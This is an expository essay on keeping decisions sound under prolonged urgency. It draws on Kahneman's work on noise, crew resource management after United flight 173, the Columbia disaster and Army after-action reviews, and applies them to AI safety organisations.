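# Practices for keeping decisions sound under sustained urgency, and their use in AI safety organisations

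## What sustained urgency does to decisions, and what decision hygiene is

Some organisations have to make serious decisions quickly for months or years at a time. Airlines, armies, intelligence services and hospitals have long worked this way, and they have developed routines that help people think well when time is short. They rehearse how a plan might fail, appoint someone to argue against it, and review an operation soon after it ends. AI safety organisations are newer to the problem. These are the nonprofits, government institutes, funders and company teams whose main work is reducing risks from AI, and many of their staff believe that the next few years may decide how those risks turn out.

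In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought professional counselling for psychological difficulties, according to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") by the South Korean journalist 이 (2026). The institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models from outside the companies. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intensive testing before each new generation of models, and to the technology itself, which was spreading and improving faster than expected.

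Those few cases come from one institute, but Spencer Greenberg's team has surveyed people more widely, across existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Luisa Rodriguez discussed the results with him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of these, 68% had trouble switching off after work and 59% had some experience of burnout. Few showed signs of a clinical disorder, but 52% said the psychological difficulties of the work hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample is small, people chose whether to answer, and there was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this comes from thinking about catastrophe and how much from ordinary ambitious work with weak boundaries. The survey also measured how people feel about their work,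 not how well they make decisions.

The pressure has external sources. The Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the time that outside evaluators had with new models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The evaluators had different jobs, so the figures don't make a trend, but they give an idea of the pace. A single company can't easily relax the pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

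### One emergency, and a year of them

In a single emergency, such as an engine fire, a crew is right to drop everything else and work through the checklist, because the rest can wait an hour. When the emergency is over, the crew has time to rest and ask what went wrong.

Sustained urgency is pressure to act fast that lasts for months or years, with no clear end. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk described to Rodriguez a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which people check the news compulsively and feel that they cannot slow down. Greenberg objects to living like this on practical grounds. Hypervigilance prepares a person for drastic action, but minds and bodies do badly when they stay in it. Even Olympic athletes who care only about winning take rest days. This argument relies on analogy and concerns individuals, but sustained urgency affects an organisation's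 plans in a similar way.

Suppose a team means to spend two days asking whether its overall strategy is still right. This week it has a model to test, and its access ends on Friday. Putting the review off by a week costs almost nothing and missing the test would cost a lot, so the team puts the review off, correctly. Next week there is another model, or a grant deadline, or a government consultation, and the comparison comes out the same way. Nobody ever decides to go a year without looking at the strategy. Fifty sensible decisions add up to it. If the plan was sound all along, the year cost nothing, but the team can only find that out by looking. Trying harder at the weekly decision won't help much either, since there was nothing wrong with the weekly decision. (Some soldiers and executives hold that speed matters more than deliberation in any case, and for them the missing review is a fair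 price.)

Urgency can also distort how the evidence for a decision is presented. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo describe the weeks before one company buys another. As urgency and enthusiasm build, serious issues move to an appendix of the presentation, the target's attractions move to the front, and the case for the deal looks better and better. They describe this as a familiar pattern but did not measure it.

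### Bias, noise and handwashing

Kahneman and Sibony, with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, coined the term *decision hygiene* in their book *Noise* (2021). The idea rests on a distinction between two kinds of error, bias, which is the average error of a set of judgments, and noise, which is their unwanted scatter. Their *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, which makes its next shot easy to predict, and noisy if its shots land all over the target.

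Organisations tend to underestimate their noise. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman describes giving the same cases to a large number of underwriters at an insurance company and asking each for a premium. Executives most often expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was closer to 50%. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (Sperling-Magro and Fusaro), Sibony describes analysts at an investment firm who valued the same company from the same accounts, supposedly using the same methods. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44%.

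Decision hygiene means using routines that prevent errors of judgment in general, without first identifying the error. The more usual advice is to find out which bias is at work and correct for it. Sibony compared decision hygiene to washing one's hands, which people do without knowing which germ they are removing, and without being congratulated for the flu they did not catch. The newsletter Blueprint quotes the book's phrase for the result, "an invisible victory". The book mainly had noise in view, but the term fits any routine of this kind.

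The case for caring about noise comes down to one identity, which Kahneman, talking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called completely trivial and yet extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between judgment and truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. The two terms simply add, so cutting noise reduces total error whatever the bias happens to be. (Squared error does treat an overestimate and an equally large underestimate as equally bad. For someone judging how dangerous a system is, they may not be.)

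If people's estimates of how many days a piece of work will need are 10 days too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days, one person's mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Averaging the estimates of four people whose errors are independent divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of people, so it falls to 20/√4 = 10 days and the mean squared error falls to 100 + 100 = 200. The average is still biased by 10 days, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares.

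Independence is doing most of the work. If the scatter of a single judge is σ, the number of judges is n and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then

(scatter of the average)² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 100 × 2.5 = 250, so the scatter is about 15.8 instead of 10 and the mean squared error is 350. Adding more judges helps little, because at that correlation the scatter never falls below about 14.1, the same scatter as with two independent judges.

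Meetings make people's errors more correlated. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that if the boss gives an estimate first and explains it, the others drift towards it and hold back part of their disagreement. The group then agrees more without knowing more. So people should write their views down before they discuss them. They can then use the discussion to find out why they reached different answers from the same material, which discussion does well. But no rule about the order of a meeting removes the errors that colleagues already share because they trained together and read the same things.

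### The mediating assessments protocol

The same idea can apply to a whole decision. Kahneman arrived at it in 1956 in the Israeli army, where interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted later success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

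In the mediating assessments protocol, decision-makers evaluate a strategic option as they would a job candidate. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein set out its steps in order in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, and Lovallo and his coauthors worked through it for a board considering an acquisition and for a venture capital firm.

1. Before evaluating anything, the decision maker breaks the decision into a handful of attributes, the mediating assessments. For an acquisition these might include cost savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the management. An organisation that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly does this once.
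2. Where they can, assessors take an outside view, comparing the case with others like it. The venture capital firm keeps a list of the dozens of founders it has met, and asks whether a new one belongs with the best of them on, say, technical skill, or in the second quartile.
3. Assessors work on each attribute separately, from the evidence on that attribute alone, and finish with a rating. An impressive product demonstration should not lift the score for management.
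4. At the meeting, members take one assessment at a time, first individually and then as a group, and accept or change the proposed rating. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole. The exception is a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud, which ends the discussion.
5. With all the ratings on display, the group finally discusses the whole option and decides. There is no formula for weighting the ratings. Experience and intuition come in at this point, late on purpose.

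The first step is probably the most useful against urgency. If an awkward question is on the list from the start, it still has its own slot on the agenda in the last hectic week and is much harder to move to an appendix.

Dozens of studies support the part about hiring, though even there Kahneman told Frueh that neither kind of interview predicts job performance very well, only that the structured kind is clearly better. Extending the method from candidates to strategies rests on an analogy. For the protocol itself, Lovallo and his coauthors had the early experience of the venture capital firm, whose members said that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. These are the impressions of people who had chosen the method, and the researchers acknowledge in the article that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". In 2022 Kahneman admitted that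 a fair amount of decision hygiene in general was "speculative", with only indirect support. The protocol looks like a reasonable, low-effort thing to try, and Kahneman was not claiming much more for it.

People may also resist decision hygiene. American judges had to follow sentencing guidelines from the 1980s until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise in sentencing then returned to roughly its old level and that the judges were happier.

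### The practices, and three questions to ask about them

Most routines for deciding well under pressure are older than the term decision hygiene, and they come from several professions:

- Crew resource management trains crews to share information, question the leader and divide their attention.
- In an after-action review, the people involved in an event discuss soon afterwards what they intended, what happened, why, and what to change.
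- A red team attacks a plan or an assessment from the standpoint of an opponent or critic (AI companies also use the term for testing a model for faults, which is a different activity).
- In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons.
- Forecasters who keep score write down probabilities and later check them against events, which protects them from hindsight bias, the feeling of having known it all along.
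- Protected exploration time is working time that an organisation reserves for questions with no near deadline and no required product.
- A kill criterion is a condition, usually with a date, that a team sets in advance for stopping a project.
- A strategy review is a scheduled occasion for asking whether the overall plan is still right.

The evidence for these practices varies a great deal. It helps to check whether a study shows a change in what people say, what they decide, or how things turn out, because evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of the next. A team may voice twice as many objections and still make the same decision, or it may change its plan and do worse.

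Kahneman's army interviews meet the third test, since he could compare scores with how recruits later performed. The venture capital firm's testimony meets the second at most. Much of the difference comes from the setting. Detecting an invisible victory requires counting, over many similar cases, how often things went wrong with the practice and without it. Armies assess thousands of recruits, and airlines fly much the same trips every day. An AI safety organisation choosing its research agenda may face only a few such choices a year, no two alike, and wait years to learn whether it chose well. It will have to take most of its evidence about outcomes from other people's work and judge how well that evidence applies to its own decisions.

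## Speaking up to the person in charge: airline cockpits after 1978 and the space shuttle Columbia

On the evening of 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, on schedule and in clear weather. When the captain lowered the landing gear, the crew heard a loud thump and the plane swung to the right. The green light for the nose wheel came on, but the lights for the main wheels stayed dark. The captain reported a gear problem, and controllers kept the plane in a holding pattern south-east of the airport while the crew worked on the problem. About an hour later the plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb six nautical miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people on board died.

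The crew had talked about fuel several times during that hour. Their conversation survives on the cockpit voice recorder, and investigators went through it almost minute by minute in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.)

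### An hour over Portland

For about the first 25 minutes, the crew did mostly what they should have. They ran the checks, and the flight engineer looked at the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed both main wheels down and locked. United's manual allowed a landing in that condition at the captain's discretion. At about 17:40 the captain radioed the airline's maintenance staff in San Francisco, who confirmed that the crew had tried everything. He told them he had 7,000 pounds of fuel and agreed to land at about 18:05. He said he wasn't going to hurry the flight attendants, who were preparing the passengers for a rough landing, and he never gave them a deadline.

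The plane was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. Shortly before 17:50 the first officer asked how much was left and was told 5,000 pounds, enough for less than 23 minutes. The captain then asked the engineer for landing figures based on about another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds still in the tanks. The first officer questioned the fifteen minutes. The engineer said there was not enough fuel, and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". At that rate, it would have left about 1,700 pounds. Soon afterwards the captain told the engineer to tell the company they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

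A few minutes later the captain sent the engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, back into the cabin to check on it. The engineer returned and reported that the cabin needed another two or three minutes, and then that they had about three thousand pounds of fuel left "and that's it". The captain said okay and explained what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown. The plane was then about five miles from the airport, but it kept flying away from the runway and was more than fifteen miles out when the first engine quit. The first officer told the captain twice that they were going to lose an engine, and the captain asked why both times before the first officer answered that it was fuel.

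Investigators found that the fuel gauges had been accurate and that the time the fuel would run out was predictable. They mainly faulted the captain, for not watching the fuel or responding to what his crew told him. They also faulted the other two crew members, for either not grasping how serious the fuel problem was or not making that clear to him. Nobody had the job of tracking fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. The first officer did not say directly that they needed to land until after an engine had stopped.

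Under United's operations manual, crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice were already supposed to advise the captain immediately. So they had permission to speak, and to some extent they did. But nobody said that the tanks would be empty at about ten past six, although simple arithmetic would have shown it, and "okay" would have been a much less natural reply to such a specific warning.

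### From the recommendation to the classroom

The NTSB called the crash an example of a recurring problem. In June 1979 it recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, press airlines to train their crews in flight deck management, teaching participative management to captains and assertiveness to the rest of the crew.

NASA, which also researches aviation, held a workshop on the subject the same year. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm write in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that the research presented there traced the human error in most airline crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. The term cockpit resource management comes from that meeting. United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981.

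The programme borrowed heavily from corporate management training. Pilots spent an intensive seminar diagnosing their own managerial styles. Many of the early courses also included games unrelated to flying, such as the popular Lost on the Moon, in which participants ranked the supplies they would need to survive. Some pilots called the training "charm school". The criticism was partly fair, because the early courses gave general advice on dealing with people without defining good behaviour in a cockpit.

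Later courses dealt more directly with the work of flying. NASA held a second workshop in 1986, and around then cockpit resource management became crew resource management (CRM) and courses such as Delta's began to cover briefings, stress and how small errors combine into large ones. From 1990 the FAA let airlines design their own training if they gave all flight crews CRM training and full simulated flights in which to practise it. By the late 1990s Helmreich and colleagues wanted courses to start from the premise that everyone makes errors, and to present CRM as a way to avoid them, catch them and limit the damage. This approach probably gives a captain a better reason to accept a junior's correction than an appeal to teamwork does.

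### What crews learn to do

Much of crew resource management (CRM) is division of labour. When something breaks, one pilot only flies the aircraft, another works on the fault, and somebody keeps track of fuel and time. The captain briefs the crew beforehand, tells them to speak up if they see something wrong, and asks for their views before giving his own.

Graded assertiveness deals with the harder case, in which a junior officer sees a problem and the captain doesn't. People in that position tend to hint, because a hint costs little if it turns out to be wrong. The training gives them a series of stronger steps to use when the hint has no effect, and one common version has four: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On flight 173, at ten to six, the engineer might have used them like this (the words are invented, but the fuel figures come from the accident report):

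1. Probe: "How long do you plan to hold, Captain? We have 5,000 pounds."
2. Alert: "The tanks will be empty at about ten past six. If we land at five past, we'll have seven minutes of fuel left."
3. Challenge: "Captain, that isn't enough. We need to turn for the airport now and finish the cabin on the way in."
4. Emergency: "We are running out of fuel and we have to land." The first officer, who is flying, turns towards the runway and tells the controllers.

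A captain with the same training ends this at the first or second step by repeating the figure and saying what he will do about it. If he only says "okay", the engineer should assume the message hasn't got through and move up a step.

Many airlines also have a rule that a pilot who challenges the one at the controls twice, and gets no adequate answer, must assume that the other pilot is incapacitated and take over. A captain with a good reason for what he is doing can keep control by explaining it. The rule also spares a first officer from having to work out, with very little time, whether the captain is ill or merely distracted.

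Since 1981 the FAA has banned non-essential talk and tasks during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. It introduced the rule after accidents in which crews had been chatting on the approach. The rule would have done little to help flight 173, whose crew talked mostly about the emergency.

### What the training changes

Researchers usually sort evaluations of training into four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether their behaviour changed, and whether results improved. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2006) used these levels to review 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled the results of 16 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness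 of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled the results of 20 studies of acute hospital care.

| Review | Reactions | Learning | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does crew resource management training work?* | Generally positive | Mixed | Mixed | Effect on safety unknown |
| O'Connor and colleagues | 4 out of 5 | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge | Large effect | Not analysed |
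| O’Dea and colleagues | 4.25 out of 5 | d = 0.22 for attitudes, 1.05 for knowledge | d = 1.25 | Too little evidence on patients |

Here d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.25 means that the average trained team behaved better than about 89% of untrained ones, which is a large difference. So there is fairly good evidence that the training changes what people say and do, but very little on whether it reduces crashes or patient deaths.

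Even the evidence on behaviour needs to be read with care. Helmreich and colleagues point out that a crew who coordinate well in a simulator, with an examiner watching, may not do so on a routine flight. They put more trust in observations made on normal flights, where the pilots face no consequences for what the observer sees. Those observations showed the changes trainers wanted when the course included simulated flights and regular refreshers.

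Helmreich and colleagues argue that accidents are too rare, and courses too varied, for accident rates to support strong conclusions about CRM training. A made-up example illustrates the problem. Suppose an airline averages one serious accident every four years, or 2.5 a decade, and CRM halves the risk. If accidents occur at random, the airline would have one accident or none in 29% of decades without the training, and in 64% of decades with it. One good decade is therefore weak evidence that the training works, and over several decades the aircraft and the air traffic system change too.

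*How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) notes that reviewers have found no clear link between CRM and fewer accidents. Its own search for evaluations in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control found 15 studies, most with weak methods. The lack of a clear link is only weak evidence against CRM, since one would be hard to find even if the training worked very well. But the frequent description of CRM as a great safety success goes beyond what anyone has measured.

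### Crews who keep quiet and captains who don't listen

Every airline has a few pilots who reject the training. Helmreich and colleagues write that any chief pilot can name them and that remedial courses have not helped much. Among pilots in general, acceptance of the basic ideas declined within several years of the first course, even with refreshers. The researchers suggest that one likely cause is a lack of support from managers and examiners.

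Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew about three decades after the first courses. Crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. The reasons people gave included fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Hospitals seem to be worse. In a 2026 survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, 32% said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful (*Cultures of silence among health professionals threaten patient safety, study finds*, from AONL, an association of nurse leaders). The figure in a 2005 survey was 10%.

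*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, and found that someone in the flight crew had raised a hazard in all but two. In 33 of the accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed such warnings. On one cargo flight that stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a light on the ground. Crews listened less to juniors than to captains, and people raised somewhat fewer concerns when crews listened poorly.

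This conflicts with the survey less than it appears to. The survey covers people's memories of their working lives, while the transcripts cover flights on which danger had become hard to miss. Noort and colleagues also counted even a mild mention of a hazard as speaking up, so the crew of flight 173 met their definition.

They also found that after about 1981, when CRM began, crews listened better but raised hazards less often, though only at airlines from countries where people are relatively willing to question authority. Perhaps captains now respond the first time, so nobody has to repeat a warning. Or perhaps the crews who benefited most from CRM no longer crash, so their flights aren't in the data. A sample of accidents alone can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often a warning saved a flight. Still, the findings are a good reason to train captains to listen at least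 as much as the industry trains juniors to speak up.

### Columbia

The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia had sixteen days, whereas the crew of flight 173 had an hour. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and during the climb a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), the agency's photo analysts were alarmed because none of the 12 camera sites on the ground had a clear picture of the impact, and nobody had ever seen such a large piece strike so late in the ascent.

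They wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's managers declined to ask for them or to have the astronauts inspect the wing. In a passage reproduced by the news site Spaceflight Now, the board counted three separate requests for images by NASA engineers or managers and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

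The managers' main reason was that foam had always come off. The original design requirements prohibited falling debris, yet after Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The shuttles kept landing safely, and with each landing engineers and managers came to see foam more as a repair job between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank. The photo analysts recommended classifying it as an anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead assigned a study due after the next launch, then let the deadline slip past Columbia's flight as well.

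NASA had responded differently to a similar strike in 1988, when mission control asked the crew of the shuttle Atlantis to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm (Columbia carried no arm in 2003). After Atlantis landed, engineers found more than 700 marks and one missing tile, which by luck had covered a thick aluminium plate.

By 2003 the shuttle had fourteen more years of safe landings behind it, and its schedule had tightened. In 2001 NASA was trying to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, and it planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers approved it. NASA then kept the date as delays used up the slack, until it had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. In the monthly briefings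 for NASA's head, more than half of the slides typically covered the days of margin left before Node 2.

The board asked whether all this had put undue pressure on people. Senior managers said definitely not, while the workforce described considerable pressure and some worried about safety. The board thought the weight of the evidence supported the workforce. One worker suspected that the date affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to. Columbia wasn't flying to the space station on that mission, but NASA needed it back promptly so that technicians could convert it for a station flight.

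The engineers who assessed the debris therefore met managers who already believed that foam was harmless and who had little time. The managers wanted to know what requirement the images would meet. The engineers needed images to show that the wing had serious damage, but they could not get any without first justifying the request. Engineers are supposed to prove before a launch that the shuttle is safe to fly, but with Columbia already in orbit they had to prove that it was unsafe.

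Assertiveness training might have helped a little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the debris team had the right expertise and good leadership, but that its remit was vague and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this the most compelling reason why communication was so poor. Unlike a flight engineer, who sits a metre or so from his captain, the debris team was some way below the managers in the organisation. The managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, though the board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

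### Who can stop a launch

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board concluded that this was not true in practice, much as United's manual had not matched what happened over Portland.

It was also an old problem. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place in 2003. A year before Columbia was lost, a task force had proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed to clear a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The board thought this proposal imperfect, but it wanted independent safety staff who could halt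 preparations or step in after launch.

The board's central recommendation was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted NASA to require images of the shuttle in orbit on every flight, so that engineers would get them without first having to show that something was wrong.

 

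The shuttle flew 22 more times, until 2011, without another loss. This is weak evidence that it had become safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two in three chance of 22 safe flights in a row. Independence doesn't remove the pressure either. In NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan warned that the agency still faced economic strain and schedule pressure.

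### Aircraft carriers and their critics

To judge NASA, the board drew on two rival theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that good design and management can make up for human shortcomings and prevent catastrophes. It came largely from studies of American aircraft carriers in the 1980s by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley. Jets take off and land on a crowded deck, many of the crew are very young, and people rotate out constantly, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers saw a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when the tempo rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck had a duty to suspend flying if they saw a danger, and was not punished for a false alarm.

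Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding parts. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow. In one of his cases, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup check on whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles away with nuclear weapons on board, and could have caused the false alarm it was there to prevent. Sagan also argued that organisations have reasons to hide their near misses, so a good safety record may partly reflect what goes unreported.

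The carrier researchers had picked organisations with good records, so it is hard to know which habits produced those records. The board found neither theory entirely suited to Columbia and took ideas from both. The deckhand's power to stop flying still looks worth copying, at least where stopping is safe. Flight 173 could not wait, but a carrier deck usually can, and so can the release of an AI model, though at a commercial cost.

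### Dissent at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have several ways to object. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, for example, promised its staff a process for anonymously reporting possible breaches. Anonymity helps with the fear of punishment that Bienefeld and Grote's crews described. Airlines have similar schemes alongside CRM. American Airlines' confidential scheme received nearly 6,000 reports from pilots in two years, according to Helmreich and colleagues, and the company could use them to prevent the same problems from recurring. But these reports mostly arrive after the event. A process for reporting breaches also leaves out decisions that break no rule, which a researcher may well still think unwise.

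Other objections have gone outside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in 2026, was about the pressure between companies, so a public letter made sense. That September, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and the attention it brought to AI safety. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. People may go public even when their managers have listened and disagreed, or have agreed but feel unable to slow down alone, so these cases don't prove that nobody inside was listening.

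None of these works much like CRM, which puts a concern in front of the person deciding while there is still time to act on it. The nearest equivalent would apply to the meeting that approves a model's release. One person would be assigned to track which safety tests were unfinished and the deadline for finishing them. Junior staff would speak before the most senior person, and a concern that went unanswered twice would automatically go to someone with the power to delay the release. It is hard to tell from outside whether any AI company works this way.

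It would work best for problems like the one on flight 173, where the crew had a gauge to read. Worries about an AI model are often more like the worry about Columbia's wing, because the evidence is missing and collecting it takes more time than the schedule allows. For those, the board's idea of taking pictures on every flight may be more useful to copy. A company would decide in advance which tests to run before every release, so an uneasy researcher would not have to prove that a model was dangerous in order to get it tested.

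## After-action reviews: from the US Army's training centres to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The US Army has a well-developed routine, the after-action review, for helping people learn from an operation they took part in before the next one begins. Each review covers a single event, such as a day's mock battle, whereas a retrospective on a whole strategy is slower and rarer. Hospitals and airlines have adopted the routine, and in 2026 several AI organisations had serious incidents to review.

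### How the Army found out what had happened

Before the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle. They could not reliably tell who had hit whom, so they judged an assault by things like the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Long after the fighting ended, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on the result and their mistakes. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, write that these critiques often lacked credibility and left soldiers resentful. By the early 1970s, there was wide agreement in the Army that the critiques did more harm than good.

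The Army first improved the evidence of who had shot whom in training. In 1973 it introduced a system in which every soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and called out the number to a controller. That controller passed it to one on the other side, who declared the casualty. Lasers and detectors later registered hits automatically, including at the National Training Center in the California desert, the first of the Army's combat training centres. During early trials of these systems, soldiers began gathering on their own initiative after a fight to work out what had happened.

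The format of the discussion came partly from the historian S. L. A. Marshall. During the Second World War, he could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he assembled the soldiers as soon as the fighting stopped and led them through the events as a group. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. Marshall wanted to know what had happened and had no interest in grading anyone, and the Army's researchers deliberately copied that attitude when they designed the review.

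### Inside a review

A trainer from outside the unit who watched the exercise usually leads the review. The trainer restates the unit's mission, asks open questions until the group agrees on the sequence of events, and only then asks why things went as they did and what to do differently. The unit has to reach its own conclusions. Participants set rank aside for the discussion, so a private can tell the commander that an order arrived too late.

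Reviews take place immediately after a short exercise, or at a natural break in a longer one. A platoon, which has a few dozen soldiers, talks for 30 to 45 minutes. Companies then take about an hour, and battalions and larger units about two. This lets each level deal with the problems it can fix while people still remember the details.

Morrison and Meliza give an invented example. In a tank exercise, the enemy destroys a platoon as it crosses open ground, because another platoon failed to cover it. An umpire would probably have criticised the second platoon and stopped there. In the review, the company first establishes that the plan implied covering fire, and then that the second platoon reached its position late. The company can then work out how to make sure that next time nobody starts to cross before the covering platoon is ready.

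The discussion looks informal but takes a lot of preparation. The trainer decides before the exercise what to record, then collects data from several sources afterwards, sometimes including a replay of the battle on a screen. This evidence makes it harder for the most senior or most confident person in the room to impose their own account of what happened.

### What the reviews achieve

In controlled comparisons covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, people who held after-action reviews, which many researchers call debriefs, outperformed those who did not by an average of d = 0.67. If performance follows a bell curve, the average team that holds a review does better than about 75% of teams that don't. This is a move from the middle of the ranking to about three quarters of the way up, not a 25% improvement in performance, as people sometimes report. In a job where everyone performs similarly,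 the absolute gain could be small. Keiser and Arthur later pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect, d = 0.79.

The 46 samples cover only reviews that met a strict definition. Participants had to work things out for themselves, the purpose had to be improvement rather than appraisal, the discussion had to concern specific events, and the information had to come from more than one source. A meeting in which a manager tells a team what it did wrong does not meet this definition, so the results are not evidence that such meetings work.

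Among proper reviews, the effect was larger when the review matched what researchers measured, for example when a team discussed its work as a team and researchers then measured the team's performance instead of each member's. A facilitator and a clear structure also seemed to help, though the evidence was weaker. The effect was about the same in simulations as in real work, and in medicine as in other fields.

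Most organisations hold reviews only when something has gone wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested this practice with two groups of Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, one group reviewed only its failures, while the other also reviewed its successes. The second group improved more. At the start, both groups had richer explanations for their failures than for their successes, which makes sense, since people rarely ask why something worked. But successes need explaining too, because a soldier who reached the right hill by luck will probably miss the next one. The field experiment used existing groups, so some of the difference may have come from the groups themselves. Still, the idea fits the space shuttle's history, since NASA took its safe landings as reassurance when it could have asked what had made them safe.

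### Where reviews fall short

Most of the studies concern training tasks with quick feedback. A soldier who gets lost knows it by the evening and navigates again the next day, so he can try out what he has learned. An organisation that makes a poor decision about research may not find out until the following year. By then the people involved remember it differently, and the same decision may never come up again. Some of the studies also relied on participants' ratings of their own performance, which may have been higher when they enjoyed the review.

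A good discussion can also produce a list that nobody uses, much as NASA's study of the October 2002 foam loss came too late to help Columbia. The Army had similar doubts about its own reviews. In 1999, when it had been holding them for more than twenty years, Morrison and Meliza still listed among the questions for future research whether trainers followed the principles and whether the written material that units took home helped them.

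In 2007, observers for the Army reported that reviews were turning into the lectures the Army had designed them to replace. This can easily happen when the trainer already knows what went wrong, the soldiers are tired, and telling them takes ten minutes while letting them find out takes forty-five. Time pressure affects the review as well as the operation, so an organisation that is always in a hurry will tend to keep holding reviews but stop letting participants work out for themselves what went wrong, which is what makes the reviews effective.

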